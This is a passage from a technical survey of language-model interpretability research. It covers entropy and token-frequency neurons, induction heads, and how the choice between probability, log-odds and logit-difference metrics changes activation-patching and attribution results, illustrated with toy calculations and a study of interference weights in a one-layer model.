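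A more serious complication is that the null space can affect predictions without changing the normalization scale. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Xu replaced each text's activations along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least with an average over other texts. With the normalization scale frozen, this moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the predicted probabilities several times more and also changed the loss more.

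Both results can hold because the size of a logit change depends equally on every token in the vocabulary, while the probabilities depend almost entirely on a few plausible ones. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and is split evenly between "cup" and "glass". Change A raises the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and lowers that of "glass" by 0.5, which makes the odds 73 to 27. The sum of the squared logit changes is 0.5. Change B moves every token's logit up or down by 0.01. This barely affects the output, but its sum of squares is 5, so B is the larger change when measured by distance. Xu found that the weakest directions contain a disproportionate share of the difference between the two most likely tokens, several times the 5% expected by chance.

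So the null space also affects the output by a second route, which doesn't pass through the scale. This may help explain why the scale accounts for so little of the effect in Pythia, a family that both studies cover. Because LogitVar counts all tokens equally, a neuron that scores low on it can still change the logit difference between the top two candidates. Direct logit attribution captures this second route if it is applied to that difference, because the logits are linear at a fixed scale.

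Some differences limit how far Xu's result applies to entropy neurons. Xu's 5% band is wider than the bottom 1% to 2% of directions that Stolfo and colleagues treat as the null space, and Xu changed everything written to that band rather than the output of particular neurons. A tenth of the texts also accounted for most of the extra loss.

### Token frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by shifting its output distribution toward the frequencies of tokens in its training data. In Pythia 410M, whose training data are public, Stolfo and colleagues found that the output distribution tends to be closer to these frequencies when its entropy is high. They looked for neurons that control this distance and called them token frequency neurons. Such a neuron raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the token's log frequency.

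The test was similar to the one for entropy neurons, but it froze a direction in the logits and left the scale free. Let v be the vector of log frequencies over the vocabulary with its mean subtracted, l the original logits and l′ the logits after ablating a neuron. The adjusted logits are

l′ + [(l · v − l′ · v) / |v|²] v

which restores the original component along v and leaves every other change in place. If the ablation now affects the loss much less, the neuron was working mainly through token frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons of this kind in the last layers of Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small. In the two Pythia models, ablating them changed the distance from the frequency distribution about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a much larger effect.

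The clearest example is neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M. When it fires, the output moves closer to the frequency distribution, even though, surprisingly, its output vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings the output closer to the true frequencies.

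Unlike entropy neurons, token frequency neurons act on the logits directly, so direct logit attribution can measure their effect. The measured effect depends on which tokens are compared. The logit difference between "Italy" and "France" will show very little of a token frequency neuron's effect, since the two words are about equally common and their logits move together. The neuron may still change the probability of both words by shifting probability to or from the rest of the vocabulary.

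### Induction and the confidence of copying

Models copy from context partly with induction heads. When the current token A has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token B that followed it and raises B's logit. This makes the next token very predictable in repeated text, so repeated text is a good place to look for components that limit the model's confidence.

Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100 sequences (an appendix says 500), each made by repeating 100 tokens from C4 once. In the second half of the sequences, both the loss and the entropy dropped sharply, as expected of a model that copies, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their average activation considerably. The team then capped each neuron in the second half at its mean activation from the first half. Capping neuron 2378 of layer 11 (11.2378) lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so without its usual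 response to repetition the model would be far more certain of the copied token. Capping some of the other neurons raised the entropy slightly instead.

The effect is weaker in ordinary text. On 1,000 C4 sequences that happen to repeat a six-token string, capping neuron 11.2378 reduced entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, fires mostly on the first few tokens of a repetition, where caution makes sense because, for example, a later "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may well introduce someone else.

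This dampening slightly raises the model's loss when its prediction is right and lowers it a lot when the prediction is wrong. Neuron 11.2378 showed this pattern outside induction too, reducing the loss on confident mistakes. In one text the model was wrongly confident that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activation kept the loss from spiking.

To test whether induction heads drive this neuron, the team ablated the three strongest ones, L5H1 (layer 5, head 1), L5H5 and L6H9. The ablation sets a head's attention to the first token of the sequence, where many heads attend when inactive. For comparison, the team chose heads in the same layers that also attend mostly to the first token but show little induction behavior.

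Ablating L5H1 cut the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to roughly 4. Ablating L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but ablating them along with L5H1 brought the activation close to its level in the first, unrepeated half. Ablating the comparison heads had little effect. Replacing L5H1's output with its average over repeated text lowered the activation only from about 9 to 8. That average no longer identifies which token to copy, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general signal that copying is under way.

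The heads don't send this signal to the neuron directly. Stolfo and colleagues split the neuron's input into contributions from each earlier component, as attribution splits a logit. For five of the six entropy neurons, the induction heads' direct contributions were small and often had the wrong sign, which made the heads appear to suppress neurons that ablation shows they activate. MLP layers 8 to 10 and a head in the last layer had strong direct contributions and probably pass the signal on.

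Adding up the induction heads' logit contributions shows which token the heads promote and by how much at the current normalization scale. It therefore omits the heads' effect on the scale itself. The same heads activate a neuron that increases the scale, which helps determine the copied token's probability. The toy model can illustrate how much this omission matters. Let A be an induction head, X the token it copies, and N an entropy neuron that responds to A.

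| What happens | Residual stream | X's logit | X's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | (3, 4) | 6 | 80% |
| A removed, N unchanged | (1, 4) | 2.43 | 10% |
| A removed, N falls by half | (1, 2) | 4.47 | 47% |

Attribution assigns A a contribution of 4 to X's logit, but if removing A halves N's output, X's logit drops by only 1.53. The drop is small because A promotes X and also makes N lower X's logit. A researcher who saw only the drop might wrongly conclude that A matters little for X, or that another head has taken over the copying.

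### Copying in newer models

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) studies the link between copying and entropy neurons in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents placed in its prompt, rather than in artificially repeated text. Output entropy is often used to detect made-up answers, but it works poorly in this setting. The paper attributes this to induction heads, which lower entropy by copying but also raise it by activating entropy neurons. On correctly answered questions where induction heads were active, ablating the top five raised both loss and entropy more than ablating five random heads, so the heads' net effect is to make the model more confident. The same ablation lowered the activation of entropy neurons in all three models tested, and ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the output entropy.

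These experiments support a counteracting path in models other than GPT-2. They are less informative about how the path works, because Kuleshova and colleagues selected neurons only by low LogitVar and did not freeze the normalization scale. Part of the effect could therefore come through the direct route that Xu describes.

Their proposed fix multiplies the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are, which lowers the warning score when the model is copying. They evaluated it by AUROC, the chance that a made-up answer gets a higher score than a grounded one (0.5 is guessing). On CoQA, a set of conversational questions with short answers, the adjusted score clearly beat plain average entropy only in LLaMA2 7B (0.79 against 0.74). In the other five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the two AUROCs were within 0.01 of each other. The gains were larger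 on some tasks with longer answers, where there is more text to copy.

Tighidet and colleagues asked whether entropy neurons also influence what a model copies. They used repetitive prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer came from the prompt, from memory or from neither. Ablating 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 had a small effect. Among answers that had come from neither source, 2.5% switched to the one in the prompt, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Among answers from memory, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2%. Ablating entropy neurons changed the source of more answers than ablating about 99% of random sets did in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only about 91% in Mistral-7B and 92.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

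The study interprets this as evidence that entropy neurons inhibit copying. It may be more interesting that any answers switched, because the models always output their most probable token, and dividing every logit by the same number cannot change which token that is. Apart from whatever the constants b(t) contribute, the switches must come from these neurons directly changing the order of the logits.

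## Probability and logit difference as measures of the same patch

Most of the effects described so far have been changes in a logit. The softmax turns logits into probabilities, and the same change in a logit can change a probability a lot or hardly at all, depending on the token's initial probability. Two researchers can therefore run the same patches on the same model and rank its components differently because one reports probabilities and the other reports logit differences.

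### The slope of the softmax

Let z be the logit of one token, and let S be the sum of e to the power of every other token's logit. Then

p = e^z / (e^z + S)

p / (1 − p) = e^z / S

The second quantity is the token's odds, and its logarithm, z − ln S, is the token's log-odds. If z rises by c and the other logits stay the same, the log-odds rise by exactly c, whatever their starting value. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Forbidden Facts* and use it to argue for log-odds as a unit of measurement.

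Probability has no such fixed exchange rate. Its slope is

dp/dz = p(1 − p)

which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and approaches zero at both ends. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes the flattening near 1 as saturation: once a classifier's top probability passes about 0.99, further growth in the logit barely registers. One extra logit multiplies the odds by 2.72, with these results:

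| Starting probability | Slope | Probability after one extra logit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.996 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.027 | 0.017 |

The slope is the same at 0.01 and 0.99, but the gain at 0.01 is more than twice as large because the curve gets steeper as the probability rises from 0.01 and flatter as it rises from 0.99. Multiplying the slope by the change in the logit is therefore accurate only for small changes. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example in which a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. All these figures are for the case where the other logits stay fixed.

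### The toy model's probabilities

In the toy model, token X has a logit of 6 and a probability of 0.80. Without component A its probability is 0.10, without B it is 0.47, and without both it is 0.01. The table gives the size of each drop on three scales. The drops in logit difference and log-odds, which the table omits, equal the drop in X's logit because all hundred rival tokens keep a logit of 0.

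| Scale | A removed | B removed | Sum of the two | Both removed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Log-probability | 2.07 | 0.54 | 2.61 | 4.39 |
| Logit difference or log-odds | 3.57 | 1.53 | 5.10 | 6.00 |

The separate effects of removing A and B on X's probability sum to 1.03, which is more than X's original probability of 0.80. A researcher using probability would therefore conclude that A and B partly duplicate each other, while one using logit difference would conclude that they reinforce each other, since removing both lowers it by more than the sum of the two separate reductions. Neither component reads the other's output in this model. The pattern in the logits comes from the shared divisor, and the softmax then reverses it.

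The starting point also matters. Suppose we begin with only N in the stream and restore the other components, as in activation patching from a clean prompt into a corrupted one. Restoring A alone raises X's probability from 0.01 to 0.47, and restoring B alone raises it to 0.10. These gains sum to 0.55, but restoring both produces a gain of 0.79, which is 1.44 times as large. Measured by probability, A and B now appear to reinforce each other, while their logit gains of 4.47 and 2.43 sum to more than the joint gain of 6.

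### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Meng et al. (2022) proposed that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts in its middle MLP layers while it processes the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower". Their evidence came from patching experiments measured in probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated this kind of experiment with different choices of method and showed how much the choice of scale can matter in a real model.

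The researchers built 145 pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens and different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49.0% and a logit 6.85 higher than the other prompt's answer. They corrupted each prompt in two ways. Token replacement swaps the subject for the one in the paired prompt. Gaussian noising keeps the subject but adds random noise to its embeddings, with a spread three times that of the embeddings.

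They then ran the model on the corrupted prompt and restored the clean outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at one token position, sliding this window through the layers and across the positions. On the probability scale, the effect of a patch is the correct token's probability in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. On the logit difference scale, it is the rise in logit difference from the corrupted run to the patched run, divided by the rise from the corrupted run to the clean run, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

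To see how much the last subject token stands out, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at that token and divided by the sum at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token matters far more than the middle ones when measured by probability. When measured by logit difference, it matters slightly more than they do under token replacement and less than they do under noise. Both metrics in each row measure the same patches. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other window sizes and in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

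If probability were proportional to logit difference, the two columns would match, because a ratio doesn't depend on the unit. Zhang and Nanda don't explain the gap, but the curve of the softmax is a likely reason. Suppose a corrupted prompt leaves the correct token with a probability of 0.001. One patch at the last subject token raises its log-odds by 4, and three patches at the middle tokens raise it by 2 each. The ratio of the single patch's effect to the total effect of the other three is 0.67 in log-odds (4 to 6) but 2.7 in probability (0.051 to 0.019). From a low baseline, probability gives more weight to an effect concentrated in a few places than to one of similar total size spread across many.

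A patch can also increase the logit difference mainly by lowering the logit of the wrong answer, which usually has little effect on the probability of the correct token. This may account for some of the credit that the logit difference gives to the middle tokens. The numbers above don't show how much each explanation contributes, but they support the claim that "the model looks up the fact at the last subject token" much more strongly when the effect is measured by probability than by logit difference.

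The windows of five layers cause a similar problem. Under noise, restoring 3, 5 and 10 layers together at the last subject token gave peak probability effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. The toy model produced a factor of 1.44 without any cooperation between components. But the softmax can't be the only cause, since Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20% on both scales. They suggest that a window also blocks corrupted information from passing through the layers in between, or that several layers carry out one computation together. They recommend trying single layers first.

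### Components that lower the right answer

Probability can't fall below zero, so it is a poor scale for finding components that hurt the right answer. In GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 lower the logit of the correct name in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Zhang and Nanda patched every head in turn and flagged those whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

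With token replacement, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could score below −0.03. The threshold for a negative head was −0.027. The head in layer 11 scored −0.022, so it was not detected with probability, although it was with logit difference. Replacing all the names with three unrelated ones lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Neither negative head was then detected with probability, but both were still detected with logit difference.

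Dividing the change in probability by the starting probability also distorts the results. Zhang and Nanda tried a metric of this kind from earlier work on arithmetic in GPT-J, and it produced extremely sharp peaks, mainly because the denominators were tiny. They advise against probability as a metric in general and recommend logit difference. One reason is that a head might raise the logits of all names equally. This would raise the probability of "Mary" without helping the model choose between Mary and John, and the logit difference would not change.

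### What each scale hides

The scales differ most when the probability is near 0 or 1. The table below omits logit difference because a token's probability alone doesn't determine it.

| Change in a token's probability | Change in probability | Change in log-probability (nats) | Change in log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | +0.23 | +0.38 | +1.00 |
| 99% to 99.6% | +0.006 | +0.006 | +1.00 |
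| 99% to 99.9999% | +0.01 | +0.01 | +9.22 |
| 1% to 0.0001% | −0.01 | −9.21 | −9.22 |

*Forbidden Facts* gives the example of a token's probability rising from 99% to 99.9999%. This takes an increase of about 9.2 in the token's logit, a very large change inside the model, but adds only 0.01 to its probability and 0.01 nats to its log-probability.

Log-probability is sensitive when the probability is near 0 but not when it is near 1. Its negative is the training loss, so it is the natural scale for measuring how much a component helps the model predict ordinary text, and some tests of attribution patching use it. Log-probabilities can also be summed over the tokens of a longer answer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) studies models that read numbers off bar charts, where one number can take several tokens, and scores each patch by the summed log-probability of the original answer minus that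 of the alternative. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a weakness of log-probability, which is that it can rise either because the answer's own logit went up or because the logits of the leading competing tokens went down, and these may involve different mechanisms.

Logit difference is the only one of the four scales that is linear in the residual stream once the normalization divisor is fixed, which is why direct logit attribution uses it. However, it measures only the chosen pair of tokens, and it can give a high score to a patch that damages the model. Suppose the corrupted prompt gives the wrong answer a probability of 90% and the right one 1%, a logit difference of −4.5, and the clean prompt gives +4.5. A patch that makes all tokens equally likely brings the difference to 0, which counts as 50% recovery even though the right answer is now less likely than before. Heimersheim and Nanda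 therefore recommend also checking the two answers separately.

Log-odds are equally sensitive to a token's logit whether its probability is near 0 or near 1. They are the right scale for comparing one token with all the others, but they can't distinguish a head that promotes "Mary" specifically from one that promotes names in general. They also aren't linear in the residual stream, because they equal the token's logit minus ln S, where S is the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits.

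Wang, Wang and colleagues used log-odds to study Llama-2 chat models that had to complete a fact without saying a forbidden word. Forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold on average compared with forbidding a wrong one. They split the final residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components. For each component, they substituted its output from the prompt that forbids the right answer, left the others unchanged, and measured the change in log-odds. Substituting the top 35 components suppressed the right answer as strongly as substituting all of them.

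The individual changes in log-odds still added up to less than the joint effect, though the gap was small when only a few components were involved. In this setup no component could respond to changes in another, so the gap must come from the final normalization or the logits of competing tokens. Log-odds remove the saturation at the ends of the softmax, but they don't make the readout additive.

### From logits to behavior

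The case for logit difference is strongest when a researcher is searching for components. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference but not 20 percentage points to a probability, because that would require adjusting its output to the baseline. A head that always adds 1 to the logit difference in favor of Mary gets the same score on every prompt, whatever the other heads do.

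A model's users see tokens, which the model samples from probabilities. If the model always outputs its most likely token, a patch that moves the logit difference from 0.1 to −0.1 changes the output, while a much larger shift from 5 to 1 does not. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has established how large a logit shift must be to change behavior meaningfully, and it counts a shift of 0.2 in the intended direction as effective. That shift raises a probability of 50% to 55% and one of 1% to 1.2%, so the same threshold covers quite different changes in behavior.

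Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure interventions directly in probability. They take a set of tokens that express a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and ask how much an intervention raises their total probability P. For a small intervention, this change is the product of three factors:

- how much the intervention spreads out the logits, weighted by each token's current probability
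- √(P(1 − P)), which they call responsiveness
- the correlation between the logit changes and membership in the concept set

If an intervention raises every concept token's logit by the same small amount ε and leaves the other logits unchanged, the first factor is ε√(P(1 − P)) and the correlation is 1. The product is then εP(1 − P), which is ε times the softmax slope.

Responsiveness is highest when the concept already has about half the probability, and low responsiveness reduced the effect of interventions by 95% in experiments on four model families and 50 concepts. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already in the model's top 2.5%. Random directions showed the same pattern, so the context seems to impose this limit regardless of direction. A logit scale would count the full increase when a token's probability rises from one in a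 billion to one in a million, even though the token would still almost never appear in the output.

Rare outputs can matter, however. Over a million samples, an output with a probability of 1% appears about 10,000 times, and one with a probability of 0.0001% appears about once. If the output is harmful, a drop from 1% to 0.0001% is important, but the probability difference is only about 0.01, about the same as for a drop from 50% to 49%.

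The two kinds of scale can also work together. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona answering yes-or-no questions, and also steered it by adding a vector of strength m to its activations. They fitted the log-odds of an answer that matches the persona with

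log-odds = a · m + b + γ · N^(1 − α)

where N is the number of examples and a, b, γ and α are fitted constants. The two interventions add in log-odds, and the sigmoid then turns their sum into a probability that changes slowly, then suddenly, then slowly again. Predictions on held-out steering strengths correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, on average over five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes for the persona to become the more likely one, so measurements in log-odds did forecast behavior here. It was fitted to averages over many prompts, though, and only holds for moderate steering strengths.

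### Metrics in recent papers

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend computing many metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting logit difference most when the metrics disagree. They consider accuracy unsuitable for searching for important components, because its threshold can hide a component that contributes a lot but not enough to flip the answer on its own. Accuracy suits the final check of a proposed circuit, which tests whether the model still gets the answer right. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes a related point about interchange intervention accuracy, a common score that applies a threshold to the same logit difference to measure how often a patch produces the expected answer.

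*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, adopted logit difference on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, as did *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a competition built on the benchmark. Work on finding circuits does not always use this measure. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use logit difference for some of their twelve tasks and probability difference for others, and one of their baselines uses KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output distributions.

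Many other papers pair logit difference with a second measure. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, plot the same patches both as logits and as probabilities. They use logits to see which components demote an answer, and probabilities to see whether the answer tokens outrank the rest of the vocabulary and to compare models whose logits have different ranges. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) adds the log-probabilities of the two answers, which catches patches that merely damage the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also records how often the top token changes. *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a flipped answer only if the two answer options together keep at least 30% of the probability, which excludes patches that wreck the output.

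In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use only logit difference. They predict how replacing parts of Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 changes the logit difference between two tokens. They choose both tokens before intervening, so the measure can't have a kink where a different token becomes the top rival. They state that their results concern this difference, not whether the model answers correctly or what text it generates.

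When a paper reports one intervention on several scales, readers can judge how much the choice of scale matters. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) does this for neurons in a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Intervening on the selected neurons changed the logit difference by 1.612, against 0.723 for a control intervention, and the probability by 0.057, against 0.031. It also pushed moves below 1% of their original probability about four times as often as the control did. The effect was larger than the control's on every scale, but the ratio ranged from less than two to about four.

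## Competition among candidate tokens in a one-layer model

In the toy model, the tokens competing with X always have a logit of 0, so anything that raises X's logit also raises its probability. In a real model, a component that raises one token's logit usually changes thousands of others as well. Those changes affect the token's probability because its log-odds equal its logit minus ln S, where S is the sum of the exponentiated logits of all other tokens. A large increase in one token's logit can therefore have almost no effect on the output probabilities. The other logits may rise by the same amount, or the token may be so unlikely that its probability remains very low even after the increase.

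### Pushes on rival tokens

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. The logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which makes the probabilities 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. A neuron then adds some amount to each logit:

| Amounts added | New logits | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 4, 5 | 20%, 7%, 20%, 53% |
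| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 7, 6, 7, 8 | 20%, 7%, 20%, 53% |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 7, 4, 5, 6 | 64%, 3%, 9%, 24% |

Adding 6 to the first token's logit and 4 to those of the competing tokens has the same effect on its probability as adding 3 and 1, because the first token gains 2 on them either way. It becomes the most likely token only in the last row, where it gains 4.

A simple rule covers small pushes. If a component adds a(j) to the logit of each token j, then

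change in ln p(t) ≈ a(t) − [p(1)a(1) + p(2)a(2) + …]

The bracket is the average push over the vocabulary, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so likely tokens count most. A token becomes more likely only if its own push exceeds this average.

Yu and Ananiadou tested whether such effects matter for finding important neurons. For each factual question, they picked the ten MLP neurons that most raised the answer's log-probability when added to the residual stream at their layer. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the answer's average probability in Llama-7B from 21.5% to 9.2%. A second ranking, similar to direct logit attribution, converted each neuron's output alone into a probability distribution. This ranking accounts for the neuron's effects on competing tokens, but not for which of those tokens earlier components have already made likely. Setting its top ten neurons to zero lowered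 the probability to 10.8%, so taking the rest of the stream into account helped only a little.

The choice between logit and log-probability matters more when researchers attribute an output to the words of the prompt. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) ran the open model OLMoE on 120 questions and scored the prompt tokens with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank input to the real one. Nguyen computed these scores for the logit, log-probability and probability of the same answer tokens. The rankings for logit and log-probability had a correlation of only 0.57, and those for log-probability and probability only 0.47.

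At any single point, the gradients of p and ln p differ only by the factor p, so they give the same ranking. The low figure of 0.47 must therefore arise because p changes along the path or between the answer tokens, though numerical error may also contribute. In a separate test on this model, the scores missed the actual logit change by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps along the path.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* gives a more extreme example using AttnLRP, which also distributes an output score over the prompt tokens. The test blanks out the prompt tokens in order of score and checks whether the target's probability falls faster when the highest-scoring tokens go first. On GPT-2 small, the ranking passed for 99% of sentences when AttnLRP started from the target's logit minus the vocabulary average. It passed for only 6% when AttnLRP started from the raw logit, far below the 50% expected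 by chance, because the raw logit is a large negative number, which reversed the ranking.

Subtracting the mean logit over the vocabulary removes any shift that all tokens share, but it weights all 50,000 tokens equally. If a component adds 3 to the correct token's logit, 5 to that of the only other likely token, and nothing to the rest, the correct token's centered logit rises by almost 3 while its probability falls.

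### Three paths to the end of ACETYLCHOLINE

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a transformer small enough to study this competition weight by weight. It has one layer with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons, a residual stream of 256 entries and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its training text was English and computer code. The model has no normalization, so a token's logit is exactly the sum of three paths:

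logit(t) = direct path + attention path + MLP path

The direct path takes the embeddings of the current token and its position straight to the unembedding. The attention and MLP paths carry the outputs of attention and the MLP. Without the divisor σ(r), each path's contribution equals its direct effect, as in the normalization-free GPT-2 models. The softmax is then the only nonlinear step between the residual stream and the probabilities.

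The training text includes academic titles in capitals, and the model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter. After "IN" it correctly predicts "E", although no path ranks "E" first. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. "E" has the highest total because it is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all three.

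For example, suppose each path adds 5 to the logit of its own favorite, 3 to that of "E" and nothing to the other two favorites, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. On its own, each path would give its favorite a probability of 87% and "E" 12%. When the three paths are added together, "E" has a logit of 9 and each favorite has 5, so "E" gets 95%.

Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying the paths' probabilities for each token and rescaling the products so that they sum to one. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) proves this for attention heads and relates it to the "product of experts", a model structure Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002. In the example, "ATION" gets 87% from one path but 0.6% from each of the other two, so its product is much smaller than that of "E", which gets 12% from each of the three.

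### Large weights that don't help

The attention and MLP paths do different things in different contexts, so Turner and colleagues split the model further. They trained a transcoder, which replaces the MLP with 4,096 features that are usually easier to interpret than neurons. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to get one weight for each connection, such as the one from the token "IN" to the logit of "utions". They call these virtual weights because the model stores only the smaller matrices. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

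The model can't set all of these weights independently, because they pass through a residual stream of only 256 entries, so some are side effects of others. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied such side effects, called interference weights, in small artificial networks. When they trained two networks that differed only in their random seed, the useful weights were positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

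Turner and colleagues count a virtual weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. The largest weight from "IN" to any logit is a clear example, because it favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A researcher who interpreted the model by its largest weights would wrongly conclude that it had learned to follow "IN" with "utions".

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

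Turner and colleagues measure how much a weight changes the output, which they call its effectiveness, separately from whether that change improves the predictions, which they call its helpfulness. If a weight adds a(j) to the logit of each token j, then

effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Var(a)

Var(a) = Σ p(j)a(j)² − [Σ p(j)a(j)]²

The variance weights tokens by the model's output probabilities p, and the last bracket is the average push from the rule for small changes. Effectiveness is therefore high when a weight pushes the plausible tokens by very different amounts. Effectiveness approximates, to second order, the KL divergence caused by removing the weight. This divergence is the sum of p(j) × ln(p(j)/q(j)) over all tokens, where q holds the probabilities without the weight.

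If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a weight that adds 2 to both logits has zero variance and therefore zero effectiveness. A weight that adds 2 to only the first logit has an average push of 1.2 and an average squared push of 2.4. Its variance is 2.4 − 1.44 = 0.96, so its effectiveness, half the variance, is 0.48 nats. Without this weight, the probabilities would be 0.17 and 0.83, and the exact KL divergence is 0.47 nats.

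For a weight that changes a single logit by a, the formula reduces to ½ × p(1 − p) × a², where p is the token's probability and p(1 − p) is the slope of the softmax. Changing the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 by 2 therefore gives a score of only 0.0002 nats.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when a researcher removes the weight, and it can be negative. For a weight that changes only one logit, the rise at a given position is

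ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−a))) + a if the token is the correct one

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−a))) if it isn't

In the example, removing the push of 2 raises the loss by 1.27 if the first token is correct and lowers it by 0.73 if the second one is. If the first token is correct 60% of the time, the average increase is 0.6 × 1.27 − 0.4 × 0.73 = 0.47, which equals the KL divergence. In general, if a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, any change to its output raises the average loss by exactly the KL divergence. A weight can therefore be harmful only where the model's probabilities are wrong. If the first token never occurs, the weight's helpfulness is −0.73, but its effectiveness is still 0.48.

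Effectiveness can be far too low for a weight that strongly suppresses a token. Suppose a weight lowers the logit of one of two tokens by 8, and the two would be equally likely without it. With the weight, the suppressed token has a probability of 0.03%. The formula uses this reduced probability, so it gives an effectiveness of only 0.01 nats, while the exact KL divergence is 0.69 nats. Turner and colleagues avoid a similar problem for weights that switch features off by calculating the change in the feature directly, but they don't do this for weights that act on the logits.

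### Results and limits of the two measures

When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" to the logits by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and all the top weights favored plausible endings in capitals. The weight for "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones, and every change it made to the output was in the wrong direction.

The size of a weight from "IN" was only weakly related to how helpful it was. In other cases size was a good guide. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text favored the pieces that make up Chinese characters, and these weights were very helpful. A feature for the ends of French and other European words, however, had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and these weights were ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moved them down the list, but some harmful weights stayed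 near the top.

Turner and colleagues also estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 weights of all kinds, chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, and the middle of the range included both helpful and harmful weights. The most effective weights were all helpful, and the best were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight of the same kind.

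They then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text held out from training:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32, and training lowers it to 3.38. Removing 70% of the weights reverses about 0.2% of this improvement. Removing 99%, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters, damages the model badly. Effectiveness was a much better guide than size for choosing which weights to remove, except for negative weights from features to logits, perhaps because the estimate is poor for suppressing weights.

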